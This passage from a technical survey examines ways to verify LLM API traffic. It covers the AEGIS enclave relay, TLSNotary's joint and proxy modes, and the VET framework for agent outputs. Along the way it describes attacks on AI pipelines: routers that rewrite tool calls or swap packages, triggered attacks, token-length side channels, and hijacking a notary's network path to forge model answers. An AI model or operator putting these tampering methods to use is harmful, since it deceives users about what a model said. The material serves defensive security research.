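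The proof first assumes that the enclave runs its program correctly. Since that program copies text without changing it, any alteration must happen on one of the two connections. If nobody breaks either connection, the provider receives exactly b and the client accepts exactly r, so the probability of a successful alteration is zero. The bound is the sum of the probabilities that these assumptions fail, one for the enclave and one for each connection. The same argument covers an answer that someone cuts short and passes off as complete. The host can still block a request or interrupt an answer, because it carries all the traffic.

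The theorem assumes, among other things, that the provider is honest. If the model itself sends a malicious command, AEGIS will deliver it unchanged. The "provider" may also be another router, as with OpenRouter, one of the three services in the prototype. For those requests, AEGIS protected the text only as far as OpenRouter, which could then read or alter it. Xie and colleagues suggest that an enclave could require an attestation from the next router before forwarding anything, but their prototype doesn't do this.

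AEGIS also relies on the hardware being sound, meaning that Amazon's attestation keys are safe and its enclaves isolate their contents. The proof does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through, for example, memory access patterns.

The design also assumes that public certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, don't issue false certificates. The enclave accepts any valid certificate for the provider's hostname. If an authority issued a false one, the host would be well placed to impersonate the provider with it, because all the enclave's traffic passes through the host. The enclave could accept only the provider's current key, but then a routine key change would break the service until the operator published a new measurement and clients checked it.

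Finally, the theorem assumes that the program copies text faithfully. A separate result shows that the client's text can reach only the program whose source the client audited, unless someone forges an attestation, forges the operator's signature, or finds two programs with the same measurement. Neither result proves that the audited source copies text faithfully, so whoever reads the source still has to check that.

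Xie and colleagues also modelled the protocol in ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks by an adversary who controls every connection. They then removed one safeguard at a time. Without the nonce, for example, ProVerif could no longer prove that each release of text followed a fresh check. When they removed the link between the attestation and the enclave's connection key, it could no longer prove that the text stayed secret. These failures show that the model can detect the attacks it is meant to rule out. Like the theorem, the model assumes that the program copies faithfully.

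### Tests and running costs

In the main security test, Xie and colleagues tried four attacks on an ordinary router and then on AEGIS: rewriting a tool call, swapping a package, attacking only when triggered, and scanning for secrets. All four succeeded against the ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The researchers also captured the traffic crossing the host during a live answer and found only encrypted data.

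AEGIS doesn't look for malicious commands, so its results are not detection rates like those for allowlists and screening. A cleverer command has no better chance of getting through; an attacker would have to find a flaw in the relay or break one of the assumptions. But the designers chose the attacks themselves, so an independent team's attempt to break the prototype would provide stronger evidence.

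AEGIS adds little delay. Xie and colleagues measured it by connecting the relay to a local server that answered immediately, which removed the variation in providers' response times. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave boundary accounted for 2.0 milliseconds. They measured a modified version of the program, because the secure version blocks connections to a local test server.

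Large requests are delayed longer because every byte has to be encrypted and carried across the boundary. The median delay was 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request, a size that a request with images might reach. Opening a verified session took another 12 milliseconds.

Xie and colleagues also tested the secure version with real services, sending 100 requests each to OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google's Gemini. All of them succeeded, with median response times between about 0.9 and 1.2 seconds, so a few milliseconds hardly matter. In a separate run of 600 requests, the median response time with up to 16 simultaneous requests stayed within 20% of the median for one request at a time.

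Operators may care more about the functions they lose, since a router that can't read requests can't store answers for reuse, translate between formats or screen prompts for abuse. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that defences have to suit the incentives of users, routers and providers, because detection alone won't solve the problem. Xie and colleagues hope organisations will refuse to use routers without a published measurement, which would give honest operators a reason to adopt AEGIS. A grey-market seller who profits from stolen credentials has no such reason, so the design protects only users who insist on it.

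### What ten planted flaws can show

AEGIS depends on someone being able to read its code, and its designers kept the trusted relay to 851 lines in five files. They also applied a broader count to AEGIS and OpenGradient's gateway, which gave 1,236 and 10,434 lines respectively, so AEGIS is easier to review. But that count excludes the enclave toolkit, the base operating system and the compiler, and a flaw in any of these could be just as damaging. Xie and colleagues expect the wider community to audit those parts once for everyone.

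The AEGIS paper tested whether ordinary users could audit the relay with a coding agent by planting ten flaws in it. Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and Codex found eight. Neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. One of the flaws Codex missed let the host control the model named in the request, so an operator could have charged for one model and used another. The other was a mismatch between a destination's hostname and its path.

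Ten flaws are too few to establish how reliable either agent is. An agent that finds only 75% of flaws would still find all ten about 6% of the time. One clean version is also not enough to establish how often either agent raises false alarms.

The kind of flaw planted matters more than the number. Xie and colleagues planted isolated violations of rules they had written down, whereas a dishonest operator would try to disguise a flaw, perhaps by spreading it over several files so that each piece looked harmless, or by hiding it in the toolkit. The operator could also run the same coding agents on its own code and revise the flaw until they missed it. Xie and colleagues call the results calibration evidence and don't claim that the audits were complete.

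A user who relies on a coding agent for the audit should also connect the agent directly to its model provider. If the agent reached its model through the operator's ordinary router, the operator could rewrite the audit's findings.

### What the host still learns

Encryption hides the text of requests and answers from AEGIS's host, but the host still sees the length of each one, when it passes, how quickly the pieces of a streamed answer arrive, and whether the request succeeded. The host can also identify the customer, provider and account, and it receives the token counts for billing. The proof of confidentiality therefore covers only pairs of requests that match in all these respects. It doesn't cover a short question paired with a long document, for example, because their lengths differ.

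The sizes and timing of encrypted packets can alone be enough to reconstruct parts of an AI assistant's response. Xie and colleagues cite an attack by Weiss and colleagues (2024), who used them to work out the length of each successive token and then used a model to infer some of the text.

A router's operator is better placed to do this than an outside eavesdropper, who must first get access to the traffic, because the operator already handles every connection. The operator can also use its own provider accounts to generate as many known answers as it likes and train a model on them.

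AEGIS preserves the timing of streamed answers, which is good for the user's experience but also gives an operator the information that such an attack needs. In 100 streamed answers, the pieces arrived a median of 3.5 milliseconds apart, compared with 3.0 for answers that came directly from the provider. Padding that the provider adds to its packets may not protect against the attack, because the enclave repackages the answer before sending it on.

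The prototype does not pad packets or hide their timing. The enclave could itself pad packets to a standard size, which would hide their lengths and still deliver every byte of the answer unchanged. The host could not turn this padding off without changing the measurement. Hiding the timing would require more code in the trusted program.

The operator also owns the accounts at the provider. If a provider lets account holders look up past requests, the operator might be able to use that history to read data the enclave hides from it. AEGIS can't prevent this, because it treats the provider as an honest service outside its control.

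### Convincing the client but nobody else

A client that completes these checks has good reason to believe that an answer came from the provider unchanged. It chose the nonce, verified the enclave, and received the answer over a connection it knows ends inside that enclave. But it can't prove this to anyone else, because it holds the session's TLS keys and could forge a recording of the session. The attestation document doesn't prove it either, since it covers the enclave's program and certificate but not the conversation that followed.

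AEGIS protects an honest user from a dishonest router. A researcher who publishes a model's answers has to convince readers who may suspect the researcher, which would require the enclave to sign receipts. Xie and colleagues mention such receipts as a possible addition, each tied to a nonce from the client.

Receipts would suit this design well. Because the enclave forwards requests unchanged, one hash could cover both what the user sent and what the provider received. OpenGradient's receipts can't guarantee that the two match. The receipt would need to include the destination, since AEGIS lets the host choose among several, and auditors would have to read the signing code too.

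Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, built a gateway that combines a live attested session with a signed record. A measurement identifies the gateway's program but not the route a particular request took, so the user sends a contract with each request. The contract lists the providers, models and endpoints the gateway may use, the order in which it may try them, and the prices. When the answer is complete, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, the provider's token counts, the charge, and a hash of the answer.

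Suppose a user requires provider A and permits provider B only if A times out. If the operator deleted the attempt at A from the record to hide a failure, the record would show the gateway starting with B. The contract forbids that, so the user's software would reject the record. If the operator altered a record after the enclave had signed it, the signature would no longer verify.

Wang and Tian ran the system in an AWS Nitro Enclave with 30 live streamed requests, and the client accepted all 30 records. Each live contract allowed only one route. They tested switching between providers separately, with simulated responses. The design doesn't stop an operator from withholding a record, so a missing record may mean only that the operator never delivered it.

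Signed records can also leak information if anyone other than the intended reader gets them. Suppose an outsider suspects that a user asked one of two questions and knows the other details of the request. The outsider can hash both versions and see which one matches the record, which Wang and Tian note doesn't require breaking any encryption. Mixing a secret random value into each hash would prevent this, but the user would then have to give that value to everyone who needs to check the record.

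*TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also keeps a router from reading the text, but without an enclave. The user's agent and the router act together as a single TLS client. Each holds part of the key that encrypts requests, so they must cooperate to send one, and only the agent can decrypt the answer. The agent then proves to the router how many tokens it used without revealing the text. The provider doesn't have to change anything, and nobody has to trust a chip maker or Amazon. Constructing a request this way added 0.19 seconds of computation on average. But the security proof assumes that both sides follow the protocol, even if they are curious or greedy, and the routers that Liu and colleagues caught injecting code would have no reason to follow it.

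## Witnessing the connection without trusted hardware: TLSNotary

TrustedARI divides one TLS client between two parties. According to TLSNotary's history of the project, Dan Smidt proposed this idea on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013. Someone who bought bitcoins from a stranger by bank transfer might later have to prove the payment, and Smidt wanted to use the bank's web page as evidence. An auditor would take part in the buyer's connection to the bank without seeing the full key or the full page.

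A working version of TLSNotary came out in June 2014, and a browser extension called PageSigner put it into everyday use. But it relied on how early versions of TLS used the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 to derive keys. TLS 1.2 replaced them with SHA-256, so TLSNotary stopped working as websites upgraded.

*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do the same job with TLS 1.2 and outlined a method for TLS 1.3. It also let the user prove a statement about a page, such as "the balance is above $1,000", without showing the page to the witness. The work interested a team at the Ethereum Foundation, which paid for a complete rebuild of TLSNotary in 2022. The project released its first beta on its blog on November 14, 2026.

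### One client, two key holders

In TLSNotary's default mode, the user and the notary together act as a single TLS client. The developers call this MPC-TLS, after multi-party computation, but "joint mode" is a plainer name. The provider sees an ordinary connection from the user's network address, with the user's API key.

An ordinary client knows the secret x behind the public value X = g^x that it sends the provider. In joint mode nobody does. The user picks a secret u, the notary picks a secret n, and the user sends the product of their public values:

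X = g^u · g^n = g^(u+n)

The provider, which has sent Y = g^y, computes the shared secret X^y as it would for any client, and

X^y = g^((u+n)y) = Y^u · Y^n

The user can compute Y^u and the notary can compute Y^n, but neither can compute the product alone.

Small numbers make this easier to follow. Let g = 5, and replace every result with its remainder after division by 23:

1. The provider picks y = 4 and sends 5^4 = 4.
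2. The user picks u = 6 and gets 5^6 = 8. The notary picks n = 3 and gets 5^3 = 10.
3. The user sends the provider 8 × 10 = 11.
4. The provider computes 11^4 = 13, the shared secret.
5. The user computes 4^6 = 2 and the notary computes 4^3 = 18. Multiplied together, these also give 13.

Anyone could break numbers this small by trial and error. Real connections use elliptic curves. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) gives the same equation for these curves, with addition in place of multiplication.

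The notary can't tell the user its 18, because the user would then have the whole secret and could forge the provider's answers. They have to derive the traffic keys from 2 and 18 without showing each other their numbers. TLSNotary does much of this with garbled circuits, a technique from the 1980s. One party writes the calculation as a network of logic gates and gives every wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each possible pair of input labels and shuffles the results. The other party receives one label per input, so it can decrypt only one result per gate. It can work through the whole network this way without knowing which bits the labels stand for.

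At the end, each party holds a random-looking share of the session key:

k = k_user ⊕ k_notary

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two values bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the user's share is 1010 and the notary's is 0110, the key is 1100. The user can't learn anything about the key from their own share alone, since all sixteen four-bit keys remain equally likely.

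The user and the notary encrypt each prompt together. The user supplies the text and one share of the key, and the notary supplies the other share. The notary sees only the resulting ciphertext, which the user then sends to the provider.

The answer reaches the user's computer first, so a dishonest user could pass the notary a different ciphertext. The authentication tag prevents this. The user and the notary each hold only a share of the key used to compute the tag, so the user can't produce a valid tag for a forged answer. After checking the genuine tag together, they jointly decrypt the answer with a random mask that only the user can remove, so the notary never sees the text.

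### Committing before the key comes out

The user now has a real answer, which the notary helped decrypt without being able to read it. They still need a record that stops the user from claiming a different answer later. Zhang and colleagues' solution, which TLSNotary also uses, is to make the user commit to the text while part of the key is still secret. The commitment prevents the user from changing the text but doesn't reveal it to the notary.

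Kalka and Kirejczyk describe how TLSNotary used the labels from the garbled circuits for this in 2024. Suppose the answer is the letter "h", which computers store as 01101000. The notary has made two random labels for each of the eight bits, and the user has learned only the eight labels that match the answer's actual bits. The user hashes those eight labels and gives the notary the hash.

Changing the seventh bit from 0 to 1 would turn "h" into "j". To commit to "j", the user would need the other label for that bit, a long random string known only to the notary. The notary reveals its secrets after receiving the commitment. Learning the missing label then doesn't help, because the hash of the labels for "j" won't match the commitment.

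Opening these secrets also lets the user check that the notary built its circuits honestly. Opening them doesn't endanger the conversation, because the connection to the provider has already closed.

Finally, the notary signs the commitment to the text together with a commitment to the data that identifies the server. When it signs, it knows neither the text nor which server sent it. The user can later give a relying party the signed record, the text and the server's details. The relying party checks the signature, confirms that the text and server details match the commitments, and checks the server's certificate.

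The software has changed since 2024. Xiang Xie, a researcher at the web-proof company Primus Labs, reported in the talk *Deploying TLS Oracles Using Interactive ZK* (2025) that TLSNotary was moving to a faster proof system called QuickSilver. Joint mode still depends on the user committing before learning the notary's part of the key.

### What the user can leave out

Every request to a model provider contains the user's API key, which has to stay secret. TLSNotary lets the user hide parts of the request and answer and reveal the rest, and the relying party can see where text has been hidden. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it, can also support claims about the hidden text.

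But an authentic excerpt can mislead. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a bank customer with little money sends customer service a message containing the text "balance": $5000, then opens the page that displays sent messages. The bank's server has now sent that text, and the customer can reveal only that part of the page. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by having the user also prove where the excerpt appears in the page's structure, so that text from a message can't pass for an account balance.

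That remedy is less effective with a language model, because a user can ask the model to repeat almost any text, and that text will appear in the correct field of a genuine answer. A relying party should therefore insist on seeing the whole answer and the whole request except the API key.

The notary would also have trouble noticing if a user published only the most convenient of many sessions, because in joint mode it doesn't even learn which sessions were with the model provider.

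### Letting the notary carry the traffic

Joint mode is slow because the two parties have to exchange so much data. In April 2026, TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* announced a faster alternative in which the notary relays the encrypted traffic between the user and the provider. The user holds the complete session key, but the notary's own copy of the ciphertext, taken directly from the connection to the provider, prevents forgery.

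TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, the technical documentation, describes what happens:

1. The user and the notary prepare the zero-knowledge proof, which takes much less work than preparing joint mode.
2. The user carries out a standard TLS handshake through the notary, then sends the request and receives the answer. The notary records all of this traffic but can't decrypt it.
3. The user proves knowledge of a secret that generates both the session keys and the check values in the handshake's two "Finished" messages. Each side of a TLS connection sends one of these messages to confirm that it saw the same handshake. Because the notary recorded them, it can tell whether the user's secret belongs to this connection.
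4. The user proves the value of the key that authenticates the provider's data. The notary uses it to recompute the tag on every piece of the answer it forwarded.
5. The user reveals the chosen parts of the text and proves that they match the recorded ciphertext.

The provider now sees the notary's network address instead of the user's. Many websites block traffic from data centres to keep out bots, so a chat website may block a notary running on a rented server. APIs for developers are less likely to block it, since most of their customers connect from servers.

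### The path between notary and provider

Unlike joint mode, proxy mode relies on the assumption that the notary is really connected to the provider. *Proxying Is Enough*, a formal analysis of proxy designs by Luo, Jia and colleagues, explains what happens if a dishonest user can take over that connection partway through.

The user first completes a genuine handshake with the provider through the notary, which sees the real certificate and a valid signature. The user now has the session key, as any TLS client would. If the user then takes control of the network path between the notary and the provider, they can encrypt an invented answer under the real key and send it to the notary as though it came from the provider. Every later proof will succeed. Knowing the provider's certificate in advance doesn't help the notary, because the certificate it saw was genuine.

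Outsiders can't carry out this attack without the user's help, since they don't have the key. The user needs control over the notary's traffic, which they could get by corrupting the system that translates website names into addresses, or by announcing false routes to the networks that carry the traffic. Most people who want to fake a chat couldn't do this, but someone with a large payment at stake perhaps could. The attack becomes easier if the notary avoids blocking by sending its traffic through a home internet connection, as some do, because whoever runs that connection could redirect the traffic for the user.

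In joint mode the same hijacking fails, because the user doesn't have the whole key until after committing to the answer.

Luo and colleagues also asked whether the user has to prove that the key came from the handshake. They estimated from other systems' published timings that skipping this proof would save 60% to 90% of the running time. Skipping it isn't safe in general, because with AES-GCM, the most widely used TLS cipher, an attacker can construct a ciphertext that decrypts to different texts under two different keys. A user who could influence what the server sent might get it to send such a ciphertext, then show the notary the wrong key and the false text.

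Ordinary web traffic is an exception. Every web response starts with a header, normally including a status code and the date, and both decryptions would have to begin with a plausible header. Luo and colleagues count at most 63 × 3,600 = 226,800 versions of the opening 54 bytes, assuming the notary receives the response within an hour. They estimate that the attacker succeeds with probability at most about q²/2^221, where q is the number of times the attacker runs the cipher. For 2^60 runs, the probability is at most about 1 in 2^101.

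This matters for language models because a user can strongly influence what the model writes. Designs that skip the proof rely on the header for security. TLSNotary's proxy mode includes the proof in its third step, so it doesn't rely on the header. All of these designs still need an honest network path, which Luo and colleagues assume.

### Why the proof convinces only the witness

Only the notary in a session knows whether it helped the user cheat. In joint mode, a corrupt notary could give the user its key share at the start, and the user could then write any answer and compute valid tags for it. In proxy mode, the notary could sign for traffic that never passed through it. Either way, the signed record would look the same as an honest one.

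Cryptographers call this a designated-verifier proof because it convinces only a particular party. According to TLSNotary, every current web-proof protocol has this limit. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the revealed text matches the session the notary witnessed, but no mathematical proof can show an outsider that the session took place. The notary's signature allows the evidence to be passed to others, but its value to them depends on how much they trust the notary.

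Companies sometimes act as the notary for their own product. Peer, an app for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, used a proxy design to confirm that bank payments had arrived, and held the only signing key. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) points out that one compromised operator could have approved a payment that never happened.

Peer has since moved the job into an AWS Nitro Enclave, mainly to cut the wait from about thirty seconds to under one. TLSNotary, which openly favours its own approach, accepts that the change made forgery harder but objects to the loss of privacy. The enclave now receives the user's login token and the bank's full response in plaintext, whereas the old notary received only ciphertext. A language model user would similarly hand over an API key and the whole conversation.

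### Needing less trust in the notary

The surest remedy is for the relying party to act as the notary. A journalist who doubts a source's claim about a chatbot could run the notary software while the source repeats the question, and then wouldn't have to trust anyone else. In proxy mode, the journalist would still need a secure path to the provider.

This works well for a bank balance, which will be the same when the journalist looks. With a model, the journalist would witness a new answer instead of the disputed one. It also doesn't suit a published transcript with thousands of readers, or a smart contract, which can't take part in a TLS session.

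Another option is to use several independent notaries and accept a result only if enough of them agree. If each of three notaries independently had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of at least two being corrupt would be about 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggested something similar for smart contracts in 2019.

Using several notaries is difficult with language models because each notary signs for its own session. A user who wants three notaries must ask the model three times and may get three different answers. This could still work for questions with a fixed set of replies, such as "approve" or "reject". It could also work if the provider lets users download past answers, because each notary could then witness a separate download of the same text. Splitting a single notary's role among several machines would avoid the problem, but the TLSNotary project says this is not yet practical.

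Some projects instead require notaries to put down a deposit, which they lose if they misbehave. TLSNotary mentions Opacity Labs as an example. This only works if somebody can prove the misbehaviour. If a notary signs for a false bank transfer, the bank's records may expose it, but a false chat transcript is hard to expose unless the provider kept records and is willing to share them. A notary with a $100,000 deposit and a 1% chance of getting caught expects to lose only $1,000, which a bribe could easily cover.

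None of these remedies works as well for model outputs as for the financial data that web proofs were first developed for. For a published transcript, the practical choice is usually a single notary with a reputation to protect and no stake in the transcript's contents.

### When the client makes the proof alone

Some vendors promise web proofs made entirely in the user's browser, with no third party. Zhang and colleagues describe such a design to show why it fails. The user connects to a website normally, records the encrypted traffic, and then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the recording decrypts to a certain text, that every authentication tag is valid, and that the text supports the claim.

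A user who holds the session keys can forge the recording before generating the proof. The proof is then correct but worthless, because its statements are true of the forged recording.

A relying party can ask of any such product what prevented the user from writing the ciphertext. In joint mode the user lacked part of the key, and in proxy mode the notary had its own copy of the traffic. An enclave relay keeps the keys where the user can't reach them. Nothing prevents it in a truly client-only product, but some products presented as client-only may use a proxy or a remote signing service in the background, in which case the relying party needs to know who runs it.

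### How long a proof takes

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks*, from May 2026, compared the two modes with a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response, hiding one byte in each. It used the same simulated networks as TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* did in January. Each figure is the average of ten runs.

| Connection | Speed and delay | Joint mode, native program | Proxy mode, native program | Joint mode, browser | Proxy mode, browser |
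|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 20 Mbps, 20 ms | 14.5 s | 1.6 s | 15.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Mobile 5G | 30 Mbps, 30 ms | 10.4 s | 1.6 s | 11.4 s | 1.9 s |
| Fibre | 100 Mbps, 15 ms | 3.6 s | 1.0 s | 4.8 s | 1.4 s |

Joint mode is slow on cable mostly because the user has to upload about 30 MB of garbled circuits before the handshake starts. At 5 Mbps, that upload takes about 52 seconds. Distance also slows joint mode, because the two parties exchange messages in about 40 rounds. On a fast connection with a 200-millisecond delay, joint mode took 13.3 seconds and proxy mode took 6.2.

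Longer answers take more time if the user wants to hide any part of them. On the cable connection, a partly hidden 51 KB response took 17.4 seconds in joint mode and 4.6 in proxy mode. Many users have no reason to hide the model's answer and can use a shortcut, which TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) measured. TLS uses a separate key for each direction, so the user can give the notary the key for the provider's side and let it decrypt the answer itself. The user still has to prove that this key belongs to the session. With this shortcut, responses from 1 KB to 51 KB all took about 14.5 seconds in joint mode and 1.6 in proxy mode. The notary can read the answer, but this hardly matters if the user plans to publish it.

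Requests don't get the same benefit, because the API key has to stay hidden and even one secret byte rules out the shortcut for that whole direction. This could be a serious drawback for model users. The benchmarks from January and May all used a 1 KB request, or fewer than 200 words, so they represent short questions better than coding agents, which may send the entire conversation and several files with every step.

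Joint mode has another drawback for live use. To save time, the benchmarks delayed decryption until the full response had arrived. With that setup, a user can't watch the answer appear word by word, and an agent can't start acting on the first part. A fifteen-second wait is a nuisance for a researcher collecting evidence, but a program that calls a model hundreds of times an hour can probably use only proxy mode.

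### If providers drop TLS 1.2

Both modes were designed around TLS 1.2, which dates from 2008, and the proof in proxy mode covers the way that version derives its keys. Kalka and Kirejczyk expected support for TLS 1.3 in 2024, but as of May 2026 PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team behind the project, listed that work as "Paused" in the roadmap on its *TLSNotary* page.

A provider that stopped accepting TLS 1.2 would therefore cut off TLSNotary, probably without knowing it. The handshake would fail, leaving no session to witness. Old signed records would remain valid, but users couldn't make new ones until the developers finished the upgrade. The same thing happened to the original TLSNotary, and years passed before anyone rebuilt it.

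Pressure to retire TLS 1.2 is growing. How's My SSL?'s *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026) announced that the site, which rates the security of TLS clients, would label TLS 1.2 connections "Bad" from December 14, 2026. One reason is that only TLS 1.3 offers key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. The rating doesn't force any provider to drop TLS 1.2.

Upgrading joint mode to TLS 1.3 is difficult because TLS 1.3 derives its keys differently and encrypts most of the handshake, including the server's certificate. Decrypting the handshake jointly would take the two parties a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues found a way around this by using the fact that TLS 1.3 protects the handshake and the later traffic with independent keys. Quantum-resistant key exchange would create a further problem, because the equation that lets the user and notary combine their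 secrets applies only to the older kind of key exchange.

The simplest proxy designs would have less trouble. In Luo and colleagues' design, the notary only forwards and records traffic, so it works with either version of TLS. An enclave relay would also have less trouble, because it can use any standard TLS library and pick up new versions through a software update, though the update would change its measurement.

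## Relay and notary compared on real model services: the VET experiments

An enclave relay and a notary can both provide evidence that an answer came from a provider's server. In December 2025, researchers at Oxford compared the two on the same commercial models as part of their work on VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a system for AI agents, which are programs that carry out actions chosen by a model.

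*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent's operator as the main adversary. A company may advertise an agent that manages a fund without human interference, but the agent still runs on the company's server, so an employee could write "buy" and publish it as the model's decision. The company could also use a cheaper model, change the market data, or hold back decisions it dislikes. Grigor and colleagues write that developers have already impersonated their own agents for profit, but they cite only a few posts on X as evidence of such abuses. They reviewed seven agent platforms and found that four left execution under the operator's control and none offered full protection.

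VET is meant to show that a published output came from the agent as described. Showing that the operator had no influence over the agent is a goal Grigor and colleagues leave for later work.

### An identity document for each agent

Each agent in VET has an identity document that lists the model, the outside tools the agent may use, and the kind of proof that must accompany the output of each. A sample document for a trading agent names GPT-4o, gives the address of OpenAI's API, and includes the public key of the notary whose signature a relying party should accept. It also lists a price service, with a committee of seven machines to confirm the price.

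The hash of the whole document serves as the agent's identity. If the operator switches to another model or another notary, the hash changes and the agent counts as a new one.

The document also fixes the code that connects the model to its data. It contains the hashes of two small functions, one that turns the agent's data into a request and one that extracts the decision from the response. A relying party who receives a decision with a notary's proof then has three things to check:

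1. The notary's signature is valid and names the right server.
2. The request and response fit the two functions.
3. The claimed decision is the one that the second function extracts.

The data must also match from one step to the next. If the price service returned 100, the request to the model must contain 100. Without this check, the operator could collect a genuine price, put a false one in the prompt, and get a genuine decision based on the false price.

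VET assumes that the outside services work as documented. It can expose an operator who rewrites Anthropic's answer, but it offers no protection if Anthropic's own service doesn't work as documented.

### Why combining proofs adds assumptions

Grigor and colleagues prove that the evidence for a whole agent is sound if the proof for each component is sound. But it is sound only against attackers whom every one of those proofs can withstand:

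Adv(agent) = Adv(model) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ … ∩ Adv(tool k)

Adv(model) is the set of attackers who can't forge the model's proof, and the other terms are the corresponding sets for the tools. Their intersection (∩) is the set of attackers who can't forge any of these proofs.

If an agent uses a relay for prices and a notary for the model, its evidence is reliable only if the operator can neither break into the relay's enclave nor corrupt the notary. An operator who can break into the enclave but can't corrupt the notary can still forge a price, and a genuine decision based on a false price is no better for an investor than a forged one. An operator who can corrupt the notary can forge the decision directly.

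In VET, each proof covers a different component, so every new kind of proof gives an attacker another target. Asking two notaries to witness the same fact instead makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to corrupt both.

The theorem holds because, if a relying party accepts a false output and all the steps fit together, at least one component's proof must be a forgery. The chance of that is at most the sum of the chances that each proof is forged. With 32 model calls and a chance of ε for each, the total chance is at most 32ε, which is still negligible if ε is.

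### Response times for five models

For the benchmark, Grigor and colleagues ran the agent on a rented Google server with a 5 Gbit/s connection. They hosted their own relay and notary in a Google data centre, with a round trip of about 5 milliseconds, and also tested a public notary run by PSE. Each message had a 500-byte request and a 1 KB response. The notary worked in joint mode, in which it holds part of the session key, because TLSNotary had not yet released its faster proxy mode.

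These are the average times in seconds:

| Model | Direct | Enclave relay | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

With Claude Haiku 4.5, the relay added 0.17 seconds (9%) to a direct call, about as much as relayed calls typically differed from one another. The notary added 0.66 seconds (37%) on the first message. On the 32nd message, it added 4.81 seconds, making the call take 3.67 times as long as a direct one.

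At the 32nd message, the ratios range from 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 7.89 for Ministral 3B. The added time varies much less, from 4.3 to 5.2 seconds, so the ratio mostly reflects how quickly the model answers. For a model that takes a minute to respond, the notary's delay would hardly be noticeable.

Grigor and colleagues describe the notary's overhead as typically below 3×. This is fair for a whole conversation with Haiku, where 32 notarised messages took 136.1 seconds and 32 direct calls at 1.80 seconds each would take 57.6 seconds, a ratio of about 2.4. But four of the five models exceeded 3× by the 32nd message. The true ratios may be somewhat lower, because the direct figure comes from a single short message and a direct call with a long history would probably take longer.

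In the VET experiments, calls to GPT-4o went through RedPill, so a notary's statement about them would identify RedPill's server as the origin, not OpenAI's.

### Why long conversations cost more

In joint mode, the agent's computer and the notary do extra work for every byte they encrypt or decrypt together. Neither runs the model, so its size doesn't affect the amount of extra work. Grigor and colleagues checked this with two Mistral models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. A single notarised message, apparently including set-up, took 2.69 seconds with the smaller model and 2.93 with the larger, a difference within the margin of error.

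Conversations become expensive because each new request usually contains the entire history. If every turn adds a 500-byte question and a 1 KB answer, the first request is 0.5 KB and the 32nd is about 47 KB. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that each session requires an upload of about 25 MB, plus 10 MB for every kilobyte sent and 0.04 MB for every kilobyte received. At those rates, the 32nd message needs

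25 + (47 × 10) + (1 × 0.04) ≈ 495 MB.

The Google server's connection could send that much data in about 0.8 seconds. A home connection with 20 Mbps upload would take more than three minutes, so the times in the table are close to a best case.

Grigor and colleagues had to redesign their use of TLSNotary to reach 32 messages. Their first design used one long connection to the model. The set-up time grew with the amount of data the connection had to carry, so preparing for six messages, the most the notary could handle, took 9.8 seconds. In the second design, each message gets its own connection, and the agent's computer prepares larger connections while it waits for earlier answers. This cut the initial set-up to about 1.5 seconds. The second design helps least with fast models, which leave little waiting time for the preparation.

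Grigor and colleagues suggest that summarising older turns would also keep requests short. The summary would need its own proof, though, because otherwise an operator could misrepresent the earlier conversation.

The delays might also let a provider detect and refuse connections that involve a notary. The TLSNotary project says its connections look ordinary to the server but might have distinctive timing patterns.

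### Putting the notary in an enclave

Running the notary's program in an enclave makes it harder for a corrupt notary to help a user forge a session. The signing key stays inside the measured program, so the notary's owner can't sign for a session that never happened. The program still handles only encrypted text, so someone who broke into the enclave could forge statements but couldn't read the conversation. Breaking into a relay would expose both the conversation and the API key.

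This protection adds little time. Grigor and colleagues ran the same notary with and without Intel TDX, and TDX increased the time for 32 messages by 12%, from 136.1 to 152.0 seconds.

The VET paper argues that trusting a notary is a strictly weaker assumption than trusting an enclave. This is true for secrecy, because cryptography keeps the text from the notary, but doubtful for forgery. The owner of an ordinary notary can sign a false statement, while the owner of an enclave must first defeat the hardware. TLSNotary therefore recommends running the notary inside an enclave, so that cryptography protects the user's secrets and the enclave protects the signing key.

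It still matters who runs the enclave. If the agent's operator runs it, a forger needs only a flaw in the hardware, but if an independent organisation runs it, that organisation must also be dishonest.

A relying party should also be wary of proxy mode in the second case. All the enclave's traffic passes through the operator's machine, so the operator already controls the network path that proxy mode depends on.

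Finding an independent notary has become harder since the experiments. According to TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)*, the project has shut down the public notary that Grigor and colleagues tested and removed the notary server from its software in version alpha.13. Their trading agent used alpha.12. Anyone who wants a notary now has to maintain the old code or build one from TLSNotary's libraries, then persuade relying parties to trust whoever runs it.

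### A trading agent that uses both

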